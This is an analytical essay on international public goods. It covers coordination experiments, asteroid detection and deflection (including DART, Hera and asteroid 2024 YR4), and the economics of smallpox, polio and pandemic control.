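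The collapse is also easy to reproduce. In their survey *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) list several experiments that reproduced it with the same payoffs and groups of 6 to 14, and others that found it with similar payoffs. They thought it was too early for a meta-analysis, partly because few experimenters had followed the advice not to change too many things at once.

The effect of weaker-link rules is less clear. In a related game, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil paid groups of nine according to the group's median effort. These groups did not fall to the lowest effort level, and usually settled at their initial median. But the game also had different penalties for straying from the median and some negative payoffs, so Devetag and Ortmann warn against attributing the whole difference in results to the change of rule.

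### What restores high effort

Experimenters have nevertheless found many ways to prevent coordination failure, so Devetag and Ortmann conclude that it is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

One way to sustain high effort in a large group is to start small. Weber (2005) slowly enlarged weakest-link groups with new members who knew how the group had played so far, and found that high effort could continue when a group grew by one person. This fits the arithmetic above. If the existing members trust each other, only the newcomer's choice is in doubt, so each member faces roughly the same bet as in a pair. The newcomer has to know the group's history, because otherwise they face a large group of strangers.

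Financial incentives can also help. Brandts and Cooper ran a game with five effort levels in which they held the payoff at the bottom fixed and raised the payoff for reaching the top. More groups succeeded as the top payoff rose. In experiments by Goeree and Holt with two and three players, players chose higher effort when effort cost less.

The improvement may not outlast the payment. In van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's experiment, the rounds with free effort worked like a temporary subsidy. Four of the six large groups reached the best outcome during those rounds, but when the cost returned, effort collapsed again, faster than it had the first time. Students who had succeeded together when effort was free were not convinced that the others would keep it up when effort was costly.

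An entry fee can work better than a subsidy. When Cachon and Camerer charged players to take part, coordination failure disappeared. They attribute this to people avoiding choices that are certain to lose money and expecting others to do the same. With the payoffs above, a fee of 80 cents would make effort 1 a sure loss of 10 cents, so anyone who has paid to play probably intends to choose a higher effort.

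Blume and Ortmann used the same payoffs as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil but let players announce the effort they intended to choose. The announcements were free and non-binding, yet they quickly brought groups to the best equilibrium.

Nonbinding promises should work well for a pure weakest-link good, because a player who plans to choose an effort of 1 gains nothing by persuading the others to choose 7. Robert Aumann conjectured that such promises would be less credible when players benefit from the other's high effort whatever they choose themselves. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested this in a two-player game where the cautious choice paid 900 if the partner took the risky, cooperative option and 700 if the partner was cautious too. Their results supported Aumann's conjecture. Declarations of intent may therefore not be enough for weaker-link goods, where a country that does little still gains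 somewhat when others do more.

### From students to states

Students in these experiments played for small sums. In the Wisconsin experiment they earned $12.85 on average for about an hour, and in the Texas experiment a typical two-hour session could pay from $5.74 to $35.30. Larger stakes don't necessarily change behaviour. Andreoni and colleagues cite work on the ultimatum game that found similar play whether students had $10 or $100 to divide, although players at high stakes became less likely to reject unequal offers as they repeated the game. If high stakes also make players more willing to accept unequal outcomes with best-shot goods, a country facing a serious loss would be more willing than a student to pay for everyone.

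For weakest-link goods, the ratio of benefit to cost matters more than the size of the stakes. With payoffs of the kind van Huyck, Battalio and Beil used, high effort has the higher expected payoff if the chance that everyone else makes it exceeds the cost of a unit of effort divided by its benefit. That ratio was one half in their experiment. If protection were worth a thousand times its cost, a 0.1% chance would be enough. A country would then need only 61% confidence in each of 14 others to justify the effort, but with 191 others it would still need about 96%. High stakes therefore encourage effort less for a weakest-link good that needs every state than they do in the volunteer's dilemma. The calculation assumes that states choose independently, but in reality they can watch each other and respond.

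Governments also talk, sign agreements and deal with each other for decades, and the Texas students could do none of this in their large groups. Devetag and Ortmann argue that the measures that restore high effort mostly make the laboratory more like the real world. This is a fair reason not to treat the large-group collapse as a forecast. But they acknowledge that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether laboratory results apply elsewhere, and have not matched their payoffs to data from real cases. We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how often states will fail to coordinate.

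Players in these experiments also had the chance to learn by repeating the same game. Over ten rounds, first movers in the best-shot game learned to free ride, and fixed pairs in the weakest-link game needed several rounds to reach the highest effort level. States may get only one attempt at preventing a particular catastrophe, though they can bring experience from similar problems. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio tested whether people learn from similar problems by having groups of eight play 75 rounds of a two-player weakest-link game, with changing pairs and a different payoff for playing safe each time. Even in rounds where cooperating was the riskier choice, the share of players who cooperated rose from 65% in the first ten rounds to about 90% in the last ten.

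The biggest difference between these weakest-link experiments and international politics may be that the students all had the same payoffs. Everybody wanted the group to reach 7, so they needed only reassurance. Announcements and slow growth would not change the choice of a government that prefers a lower level of protection.

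## Asteroid detection and deflection

In his Resources commentary, Barrett imagines a massive asteroid that will hit Earth in 25 years and almost certainly drive humanity extinct. Engineers know several ways to change its orbit. Barrett predicts that one country would pay to deflect the asteroid out of self-interest, and he thinks the only possible obstacle is technical feasibility.

Anomaly, summarising Barrett's book, expects asteroid defence to be undersupplied unless states coordinate, because leaders would rather another capable country paid for it.

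In this story, everybody already knows about the asteroid. But most of planetary defence (protecting Earth from asteroids and comets) is a search for objects that nobody has seen yet and that will probably miss. A country has much less reason to pay for that search on its own.

### What one country stands to lose

The table below gives the expected loss for the United States, the largest spender on planetary defence. The yearly chances of impact are rounded from NASA's estimates. The damage figures are illustrative assumptions: a 140-metre asteroid devastates 5,000 square kilometres, a one-kilometre asteroid kills a tenth of all people by darkening the sky and ruining harvests, and a ten-kilometre asteroid kills everyone. Each American death counts as a loss of $13 million, close to the value US agencies use when weighing the cost of safety rules.

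| Diameter | Chance of impact per year | American deaths | Expected yearly loss with no surveys | Expected yearly loss today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 1 in 20,000 | 175,000 if it hits the US | $2 million | $1 million |
| 1 km | 1 in 700,000 | 34 million | $630 million | $32 million |
| 10 km | 1 in 100 million | 340 million | $44 million | Near zero |

The US covers about 2% of Earth's surface, so about one in fifty of the 140-metre impacts would strike it. The last column accounts for the asteroids astronomers have already catalogued, which include about 45% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, about 95% of those at least a kilometre across, and probably all of the ten-kilometre ones. None of the catalogued asteroids has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years.

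Barrett's argument holds by a wide margin for a known threat. If astronomers found a one-kilometre asteroid that might hit Earth, the US alone would stand to lose about $440 trillion on these assumptions. A $100 billion deflection effort that was sure to work would be worth its cost to the US if the chance of impact exceeded about 1 in 4,000.

The early searches were also a good investment for a single country. Spaceguard, NASA's first sustained survey, began in 1998 and cost about $4 million a year, when the expected loss to the US from impacts was around $680 million a year. If the survey had averted a tenth of that loss, the benefit to the US would have been 17 times the cost.

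The case for one country continuing the search alone is weaker. The remaining expected loss to the US is about $33 million a year, while NASA now spends around $300 million a year on planetary defence. For the whole world, the equivalent figure is about $800 million a year if every life is valued equally. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the impact of a one-kilometre asteroid would kill a tenth of humanity, and much of today's spending goes on a telescope whose discoveries will stay useful for decades. Still, the remaining search looks like a case where theory predicts underprovision, because it is clearly worth its cost to the world but it is doubtful that it is worth it to any one country.

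### Surveys and warnings

Asteroid surveys are close to an aggregate-effort good, because each telescope covers parts of the sky or times of the night that others miss. Their contributions do not simply add up, however, because two telescopes can discover the same asteroid, and one exceptional instrument can do more than many ordinary ones.

In 2005, the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects of 140 metres or more by 2020. In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, Dreier (2019) points out that Congress provided no money for the task and that NASA had found only 40% by January 2019. The share has since risen slowly to the roughly 45% used above.

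NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to find most of the rest. Infrared helps because dark asteroids reflect little sunlight but still give off heat. The Planetary Society, an American space advocacy group, analysed the White House's April 2026 proposal in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. It reported that the telescope was then in its peak development phase, with launch due within two years.

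Asteroid warning depends on sharing data. A single observatory usually sees a new asteroid for too short a time to establish its orbit, so observatories around the world send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) then separately calculate the chance of impact. USC Scribe's *Asteroids Know No Borders* describes the United Nations plan for an International Asteroid Warning Network, now in place, through which countries would pool what they know. Sharing takes little effort and gives every contributor a better forecast, so countries have little reason to withhold data.

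### DART and what it proved

Deflection is the task Barrett had in mind as a single best effort. NASA tested it on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a 151-metre moon of the larger asteroid Didymos, at 6.1 km per second. Hitting a moon made the result easy to measure, because astronomers could time its orbit from Earth before and after the impact. Universe Today's *Hera Probe Sees Asteroid Pair Separately for First Time* (2026) gives the original goal as changing the orbital period by at least 73 seconds. DART shortened it by about 33 minutes, partly because rubble flying off the asteroid pushed it the opposite way, as exhaust pushes a rocket.

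ESA sent another spacecraft, Hera, to inspect the damage. Its first close images, published in November 2026, show a crater across the width of Dimorphos. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that Dimorphos is also tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting the pair. According to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026), Hera will release two small satellites in January 2027, and one will use radar to look inside an asteroid for the first time. Engineers need this information because an asteroid with a different interior might throw off less rubble when hit and so move less.

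DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same change to an asteroid orbiting the Sun on its own would alter how long each orbit takes, so with every orbit the asteroid would get further ahead of or behind where it would otherwise have been. The displacement is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. After ten years it would be about 2,600 km, less than half of Earth's radius, so an asteroid headed for the centre of the Earth would still hit. For the asteroid to miss, the push would have to come about 25 years before the predicted impact, or slightly earlier to allow for Earth's gravity.

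Barrett's asteroid would be much harder to move. A one-kilometre asteroid has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos and a ten-kilometre one about 290,000 times, if their densities are similar, so the same impact would change their speed proportionally less. Bigger spacecraft or earlier warning would help, and so might a nuclear explosive, though nobody has tried one on an asteroid. DART is therefore good evidence that one country can deflect an asteroid that would ruin a region, but much weaker evidence that it can deflect one that could end civilisation.

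Asteroid deflection complicates the best-shot label because the effects of several spacecraft impacts on one asteroid add up. Deflecting a large asteroid could therefore require aggregate effort with a threshold, where the impacts achieve nothing unless their combined effect is enough to make the asteroid miss Earth. One rich country could still launch all the spacecraft.

China plans its own deflection test, in which one spacecraft would strike a small asteroid while another observed. Chinese officials have spoken of a launch around 2027.

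### The case of 2024 YR4

The warning system had its most serious test so far in early 2025. The ATLAS survey, which NASA funds and the University of Hawaii runs, had discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed closest to Earth. Early estimates put the asteroid at 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to wreck a city, and it had some chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032.

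Observatories in several countries tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 as it moved away from Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, issued a notification on 29 January 2025, after the chance of impact had passed 1%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004% by 24 February.

The probability changed during those weeks because astronomers had new measurements, not because anything about the asteroid changed. Astronomers start with a long strip of places where an asteroid might be on the day in question, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that strip that Earth covers. As new measurements shorten the strip, Earth covers more of what is left and the probability rises. If a later measurement shortens the strip so that it no longer includes Earth, the probability falls sharply. We should usually expect a rise to a few percent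 and then a sudden fall when an asteroid is going to miss.

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies that ESA chairs, discussed how to respond to 2024 YR4 and chose to wait for more observations. The group starts to consider missions when an object larger than about 50 metres has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. It can only advise, so each government would have had to decide for itself whether to launch a mission.

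It is unclear who would have launched a mission. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. The United States, China, Japan and almost all of Europe, which have most of the experience of sending spacecraft to asteroids, lay off that line. India lay on it and can send spacecraft to other planets, but had never flown an asteroid mission.

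Barrett's argument may therefore fail at the first step for an asteroid this small. Deflecting it would have protected a few countries along a line, while the countries capable of deflecting it were elsewhere and had little to lose directly. They might still have acted out of concern for others or for prestige, but Barrett's extinction case is so convincing because it relies on self-interest.

### Who pays for planetary defence

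NASA's budget shows how much of the American contribution goes to a single telescope. The figures are in millions of dollars and come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Fiscal year | Planetary defence | NEO Surveyor | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 | 41.0 |
| 2026 (requested) | 304.2 | 266.3 | 37.9 |
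| 2027 (planned) | 346.3 | 305.5 | 40.8 |
| 2028 (planned) | 81.0 | 37.1 | 43.9 |

The 2026 request comes to about 90 cents per American. Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, more than the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports a congressional committee's figure of $283.7 million, which should keep the launch on schedule.

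The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut planetary science funding by 26%, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), but it would still fund the NEO Surveyor telescope.

Europe's spending is harder to isolate. ESA's *CM25 delivers for business* reports that member states agreed a combined budget of €22.3 billion in late 2025. The trade outlet Space Daily puts the Space Safety programme's share at roughly 4%, or about €300 million a year over three years, but that also covers space weather forecasting and removing debris from orbit. The planetary defence part includes Ramses, a mission to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass about 32,000 km from Earth in April 2029. China doesn't publish a comparable figure.

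The United States has about 4% of the world's people but probably spends more on planetary defence than all other countries combined. This is consistent with the best-shot rule, which predicts that one large country will pay most of the cost. The Richmond Fed notes that wealthy countries also have the most to lose economically from an asteroid strike, and that the US, the UK and the European Union have been the most active funders.

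Free riding may explain the shortfall, but a country may also spend too little because it puts this year's urgent problems ahead of an asteroid impact that might not happen for thousands of years. Both lead to a small budget, and the best way to tell them apart is to look at a period when there was no other country to free ride on.

The 2000s were such a period. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) quotes a US National Academies report that found the United States was the only country with an active, government-sponsored search for hazardous asteroids. NASA spent $3.3 million on it in 2008. Free riding can't explain why the US spent so little, because no other government was about to take over and, on the figures above, the US itself had a great deal to gain.

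The later increases don't look like a response to the size of the danger either. NASA first asked for a large increase, to $20.4 million, in its 2011 budget, when the Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to know which ones they could reach. NASA doubled its request to $40 million in the 2014 budget, alongside a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. Congress began adding money for DART in 2017, probably with some encouragement from the delegation from Maryland, home of the laboratory that built it. By 2023 spending had reached $137.8 million.

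For years, hardly anyone made planetary defence a priority, even though people favoured it. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes it as one of the few issues with long-standing support from both American parties.

According to Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, the American judge Richard Posner found in his book *Catastrophe* that asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism all received less attention than they deserved. Contributions combine differently in these four cases, so the best-shot rule is unlikely to be the main reason all four are neglected.

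The evidence is thinner for countries other than the US. Their low spending in the 2000s fits free riding and neglect equally well. If free riding were the only explanation, Europe should have reduced its own effort as American spending grew. Instead it paid for Hera and then, as Space Daily reports, gave the Space Safety programme more than it had requested. ESA's *Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme* mentions a motive unrelated to asteroids, stimulating a competitive European space industry. Contracts and skilled jobs stay with the country that pays, and they probably explain part of the American spending too, although these benefits are small compared with the profits from a technology that its maker can sell.

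### Partial deflections, waiting and backups

Earth moves by its own diameter in about seven minutes, so to turn a direct hit into a miss, a mission must make the asteroid arrive at least three and a half minutes early or late. If the mission shifts the arrival by only two minutes, the asteroid still hits, but thousands of kilometres from the original impact point.

A deflection that falls short can leave some people worse off than if nobody had tried. If 2024 YR4 had been heading for South Asia, a push that was too weak might have brought it down in Africa instead. An attempted deflection is a new risk for the countries that the impact point could move to, so it does not meet the condition that a global public good should benefit people everywhere. Countries may also disagree about the direction of the push. It is easiest to move the impact point towards the nearer edge of the Earth, but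 the countries between that edge and the original impact point would have good reason to prefer the opposite direction.

A government could reasonably worry about being blamed if its mission shifted the impact point into another country, which gives it another reason to let someone else act first. This volunteer's dilemma is a minor problem for an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction, because a mission would cost very little compared with the loss, but it could be serious when the asteroid threatens another country's city.

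Delay also makes deflection harder. The push an asteroid needs is inversely proportional to the time left, so a threat that one DART-sized impact could deflect with 25 years' notice would take two and a half such impacts with ten years' notice and five with five years' notice. If governments wait for each other, or for the odds of a collision to become clear, a deflection that one of them could have carried out cheaply may become impossible for all of them.

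If everybody wants to act, a second mission is a waste only after the first has succeeded, although the pure best-shot formula implies that it is a waste regardless. If each mission has an independent 80% chance of working, one mission leaves a 20% chance of disaster and two leave 4%. For a 140-metre asteroid certain to strike the United States, with the losses assumed earlier, the second mission would be worth about $360 billion to the US before launch. DART cost well under $1 billion, so a country willing to pay for one mission should normally want several.

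Separate missions need a common plan, because if one spacecraft speeds the asteroid up and another slows it down, their effects cancel. The missions also need to avoid sharing the same causes of failure. Two copies of the same spacecraft give much less protection than the 4% figure suggests if both rely on the same wrong guess about the asteroid's composition. A backup from a second agency, with its own design and estimates, may therefore be worth more than another launch by the first. So China's test would be useful to other countries even though NASA has already shown that an impact can move an asteroid.

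## Disease eradication and pandemic containment

Disease eradication is an especially clear example of a weakest-link public good, because success in one country can't make up for failure in another. One country can deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf, but a disease is eradicated only when every country has eliminated it, meaning that it no longer spreads there. Until then, travellers can carry the infection back to countries that had eliminated it. What is now Bangladesh stopped smallpox in 1970, but refugees brought it back in 1972, after the war of independence.

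### Barrett's eradication game

Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, starts from R₀, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a fully effective vaccine reaches a fraction p of the population, each case leads to (1 − p)R₀ new ones. The disease dies out once p reaches the critical level

p* = 1 − 1/R₀

For polio, R₀ is about 6, so p* is about 83%. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as large, which puts p* above 90%. With N countries, eradication requires

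min(p₁, …, p_N) ≥ p*

Polio eradication follows the weakest-link rule with a threshold. If the country with the lowest vaccination rate raises it from 20% to 70%, it saves many lives, but polio survives because 70% is still below the threshold.

Short of eradication, countries have a reason to free ride. A country that vaccinates more people exports fewer infections, so its neighbours can vaccinate fewer. Eradication changes the incentive because every country can then stop vaccinating for good. Until then, a country that has eliminated the disease must keep paying for vaccination to protect itself from imported cases. The last country to eliminate the disease can stop vaccinating as soon as it is sure the disease is gone, so it may want to eliminate it even if it would not have been the first to do so.

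Whether it does depends on costs and benefits. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, separates four cases.

| Who gains from eradication | What countries do on their own | What eradication requires |
|---|---|---|
| The world as a whole would lose | Control the disease | Nothing, since control is better |
| Each country gains by eliminating the disease, whatever the others do | All eliminate it | Nothing |
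| Each country gains by eliminating it only if all the others do | All control it or all eliminate it | Assurance that the others will finish |
| The world gains, but the last country would lose | Control the disease | Enforcement or payment |

The third case resembles the weakest-link experiments, in which everyone preferred the same outcome but doubted the others. In the fourth, reassurance doesn't help.

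Suppose the last country with the disease spends $9 million a year on vaccinating people and treating cases. At a discount rate of 3%, ending that expense permanently is worth $300 million to the country, so it will eliminate the disease if the final campaign costs $200 million. If a civil war raises the cost to $500 million, it will settle for control, even if the rest of the world would save $1 billion a year from eradication. The other countries could make elimination worthwhile for it by contributing a little over $200 million.

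Barrett expects the fourth case to arise often, but when countries are alike, his equations produce it only under fairly extreme conditions. Let c be the cost of vaccinating one person, b the cost of an infection, and α the share of infection risk that originates at home. Once all the other countries have eliminated the disease, only the domestic risk remains, so the last country has less reason to eliminate it. Even so, with R₀ = 6 and a 3% discount rate, the last country refuses only if αb is less than about 0.5% of c.

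However, the equations assume that the final campaign costs no more per person than ordinary vaccination. The fourth case is more plausible when the last country has a mild form of the disease, or when the people who still need vaccinating live in a war zone.

### How smallpox ended

Smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people in 1967 and killed 1.5 to 2 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign that January, when 31 countries and territories still had the disease. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign (Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues, 1988), is the source of the figures below, which are in the dollars of the time.

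| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| International contributions, 1967–79 | 98 |
| Spending by countries with endemic smallpox, 1967–79 | about 200 |
| Yearly cost of smallpox to developing countries, 1967 | at least 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of smallpox to industrialised countries, 1967 | about 350 |

Barrett compares the yearly cost of smallpox with the international contributions to eradication alone and gets a benefit-cost ratio of about 450 to 1. Including what the endemic countries spent reduces the ratio to about 150 to 1, and an earlier estimate by Barrett was 90 to 1. The estimate of what smallpox cost developing countries is also rough, because it consists mostly of lost earnings extrapolated from an Indian study. But no plausible correction would make eradication a bad investment.

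The savings in the United States are better documented. In 1968, Americans spent about $150 million on protection against smallpox, which no longer occurred in the country, and nine people died from the vaccine. According to Fenner and colleagues, the US now saves as much every 26 days as it contributed to the entire eradication campaign.

At a 3% discount rate, the American savings from smallpox eradication were worth about $5 billion, or 50 times all the international contributions to the campaign. The US could therefore have paid the entire international bill itself and still profited. This made financing the campaign closer to a best-shot good, even though eliminating the disease was a weakest-link task.

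The smallpox eradication campaign was always short of money. In 1966, WHO's member states approved its first special budget, $2.4 million for 1967, by only two votes. Cash contributions from all donors averaged less than $200,000 a year over the first seven years. The US gave the most, but the campaign met its needs only after other countries, especially Sweden, increased their contributions. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that theory would not have predicted this difficulty.

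Barrett suggests that the US hoped others would contribute and thought they ought to. He also points out that the benefits were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. Fenner and colleagues found that governments and agencies rarely stayed interested for more than five or six years, partly because prevention produces no grateful patients. As with asteroids, both free riding and neglect seem to have kept contributions down.

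By September 1973, only Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia still had endemic smallpox. India had a strong incentive to eliminate the disease, since Barrett puts its gain at about $150 million a year and its extra cost at only $17 million in total. It had tried and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise, so it needed practical help.

WHO had no power to compel anyone, so its staff relied on persuasion and sometimes went directly to heads of state. They also changed the method, with tens of thousands of health workers in Asia searching for cases and containing each outbreak. This worked because smallpox has an unmistakable rash and people without symptoms didn't spread it. The new method also made it less important to reach very high vaccination rates everywhere. Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974, and the other three Asian countries in 1975.

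The campaign then moved its staff and money to Ethiopia, which had a milder form of smallpox, few roads and widespread fighting. Local volunteers and teams with helicopters contained the last outbreak there in August 1976. But refugees had carried the disease into Somalia, and it took an emergency effort by staff from many countries to end the last natural outbreak, in October 1977.

Countries still needed to trust that the disease was gone before they stopped vaccinating. Twenty-two international commissions visited 63 countries, with permission to go anywhere and inspect any record. WHO's member states accepted the result in May 1980. These inspections provided the assurance that the third case in Barrett's table requires.

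### Polio's last two countries

In 2004, health officials expected to end polio by about 2005. Wild poliovirus cases have fallen by 99.9% since 1988, but the virus has never stopped spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports 48 cases for the year to late October, 42 in Afghanistan and six in Pakistan. UA.News' *Pakistan records seven cases of wild poliovirus since start of year* (2026) reports a seventh case in Pakistan. In 2025, Afghanistan had 21 cases and Pakistan had 31, so the rise in Afghanistan has largely offset the fall in Pakistan.

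Polio is much harder to find than smallpox, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis and people without symptoms spread the virus. Health workers therefore have to vaccinate nearly every child several times, rather than search for patients and vaccinate the people around them.

Oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where few people are immune and regain the ability to paralyse. Africa has had no native wild poliovirus since at least 2020, but it still has outbreaks of these vaccine-derived strains. *World Polio Day* (Ake, 2026) reports that health workers vaccinated 168 million children in 22 African countries in the first nine months of 2026, yet the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no money for the extra rounds its outbreak required.

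The weakest link may be a province or a group of parents rather than a whole country. Books and Ideas traces the start of polio's endless "last mile" to resistance in Nigeria in 2003, when the country had half the world's cases. Several northern states suspended vaccination because of rumours about the vaccine, and the virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 polio-free countries. In Pakistan, attackers killed two police officers guarding a vaccination team in September 2026. Spending more on guards and vaccinators can't make parents trust them.

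Funding has also become less secure. TRT World's *WHO warns US cuts may delay polio eradication* reported that $133 million in US money was missing from the 2025 budget and that the shortfall to 2029 was $2.4 billion. Donors pledged about $1.9 billion that December, much of it from the Gates Foundation and Rotary International, a service club that has spent more than $3 billion on polio. The UK has since decided to stop funding the eradication programme directly. In *World Polio Day*, Levin (2026) reports doctors' warnings that the decision comes as British vaccination rates fall and the virus turns up more often in sewers.

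Rich countries have less to gain from polio eradication than they had from smallpox eradication. Barrett estimated in 2004 that ending polio vaccination would save the world $1.5 billion a year and the US $230 million. But most rich countries now use an inactivated vaccine, which can't cause outbreaks, and they will probably keep using it for years after the last wild case.

Stopping polio vaccination is also risky unless countries do it together. If one country kept using the live vaccine, the vaccine virus could spread to countries that had stopped vaccinating. In *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game*, Barrett treats this coordination problem as a separate game that countries must solve before they can collect the savings from eradication.

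### Three tasks in a pandemic

When a new disease appears, the world has to detect it, then slow its spread and develop a vaccine. These tasks depend on countries' efforts in different ways, and COVID-19 provides evidence on each.

Early detection depends on the country where the disease starts, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to start in any of five countries, four with a 90% chance of catching it early and one with a 10% chance. The overall chance of an early warning is 74%, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule it would be 10%. But raising the fifth country to 90% would add 16 percentage points, while making one of the others perfect would add only two. Detection is therefore a weaker-link good, especially if new diseases are most likely to emerge in the countries with poor surveillance.

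A second country can sometimes give the warning if the first one doesn't, but by then the disease has already crossed a border. Thailand identified the first COVID-19 case outside China on 13 January 2020. Doctors in Wuhan had noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia in December, and police had reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. The Chinese government did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. China had capable laboratories and a reporting system built after the SARS epidemic of 2003, so secrecy was a bigger problem than a lack of resources.

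Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton later estimated that China would have had 95% fewer cases by the end of February if it had started its controls three weeks earlier. The figure comes from a model and applies only to China, but it shows how much a few weeks can matter when cases are doubling every few days.

Discovering a vaccine is much closer to best shot. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. In December, the UK became the first country to authorise the vaccine that Germany's BioNTech developed with Pfizer, and people around the world could benefit from it.

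Further attempts were still useful because nobody knew beforehand which vaccine candidates would work, and some failed, including two from the drug company Merck. Having several successful vaccines also meant that more factories could produce doses. This makes vaccine development a better-shot good, for much the same reason that a second asteroid mission is worth launching before the first has succeeded.

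Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot public good, but it protects everyone only if someone also pays to manufacture and deliver the doses. Doses are private goods, because a dose given to one person can't be given to another and a government can refuse to export it. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had been vaccinated against COVID-19, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

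Slowing the spread is closer to an aggregate-effort good. Every infection that a country prevents is one that can't spread abroad or give the virus another chance to mutate. Variants that later spread around the world were first identified in countries including Britain, South Africa, Brazil and India, so large outbreaks in rich countries, as well as poorer ones, endangered other countries. The effects of each country's efforts don't simply add up, because one imported case does much more harm in a country with no cases than in one that already has thousands.

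### Countries that protected themselves

*The Corona-Pandemic*, a 2020 game-theory paper, takes a view close to the weakest-link rule. It argues that an outbreak anywhere puts every other country at risk, and that rich countries may be unable to control an outbreak by themselves. The experience of a few countries shows that outcomes can differ even when the danger is shared.

New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners on 19 March 2020 and eliminated COVID-19 at home within a few months. By the end of 2021, it had recorded about 50 deaths from the disease, or 10 per million people, compared with roughly 2,500 per million in the United States. Taiwan recorded only seven deaths in 2020, even though it is close to China and excluded from WHO membership.

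These countries built something like the inner wall in Brooks's version of Anarchia, and being an island helped, but the border restrictions caused hardship. New Zealand didn't fully reopen its border until the end of July 2022, and many citizens abroad had to enter a lottery for a quarantine place before they could come home.

Vietnam has long land borders, including one with China, but recorded only 35 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. The more infectious Delta variant arrived in 2021, when few Vietnamese had been vaccinated, and more than 30,000 people died by the end of the year. New Zealand also abandoned elimination because of Delta, but most of its adults were vaccinated before the virus became widespread. Border controls delayed the spread of the virus in both countries, and the number of lives this saved depended on how quickly people could get a vaccine developed abroad.

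The results fit a weaker-link rule. Failures elsewhere made safety more expensive and harder to maintain, but a capable government could still avoid most of the deaths. A disease that spread more easily, or one for which nobody could find a vaccine, would be closer to a strict weakest-link case, since a country can't stay closed forever.

### Why the weak links are weak

In 2017, a World Bank working group estimated that basic preparedness, including disease surveillance and laboratories, would cost most countries about $0.50 to $1.50 per person a year. Governments in low-income countries spend about $10 per person a year on health from their own revenue, so $1 would take about a tenth of that spending, compared with less than a thousandth in most rich countries.

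A poor country also has more urgent uses for the money. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, while a new pandemic may never start in any particular country. Ethiopia faced a similar choice in the 1970s. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that famine was a much bigger problem there than the mild form of smallpox then circulating. A government with such priorities might respond to payment but not to reassurance, like the reluctant country in the five-country example.

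Campaigns against single diseases built some of the disease surveillance in poor countries. Nigeria used staff and facilities from its polio programme to stop an Ebola outbreak in 2014. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes what remains of such networks in Africa as polio projects end, including volunteers in Ethiopia who map migration routes. Cutting a polio budget may therefore also weaken detection of other diseases.

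Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help low- and middle-income countries pay for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. That year, the World Bank and WHO estimated that these countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international finance. The fund awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, and then offered $500 million in a third. The three rounds total about 13% of one year's estimated need. The International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024, more than a thousand times the estimated yearly need.

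### The penalty for honest reporting

A country that can detect an outbreak may still prefer not to report it. Suppose its health ministry finds a cluster of cases with a 5% chance of becoming a pandemic. Reporting the cluster will cost the country $1 billion in lost travel and trade. If a pandemic follows, the early warning will save the country $10 billion and the rest of the world $1 trillion. The country's expected benefit is $500 million, so it loses by reporting, while the world as a whole would gain about $50 billion. A government that foresees this choice also has less reason to build a good laboratory.

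The losses can be large even when an outbreak turns out to be small. By one common estimate, India lost $1.7 billion in 1994 after a plague outbreak in Surat led other countries to restrict travel and trade.

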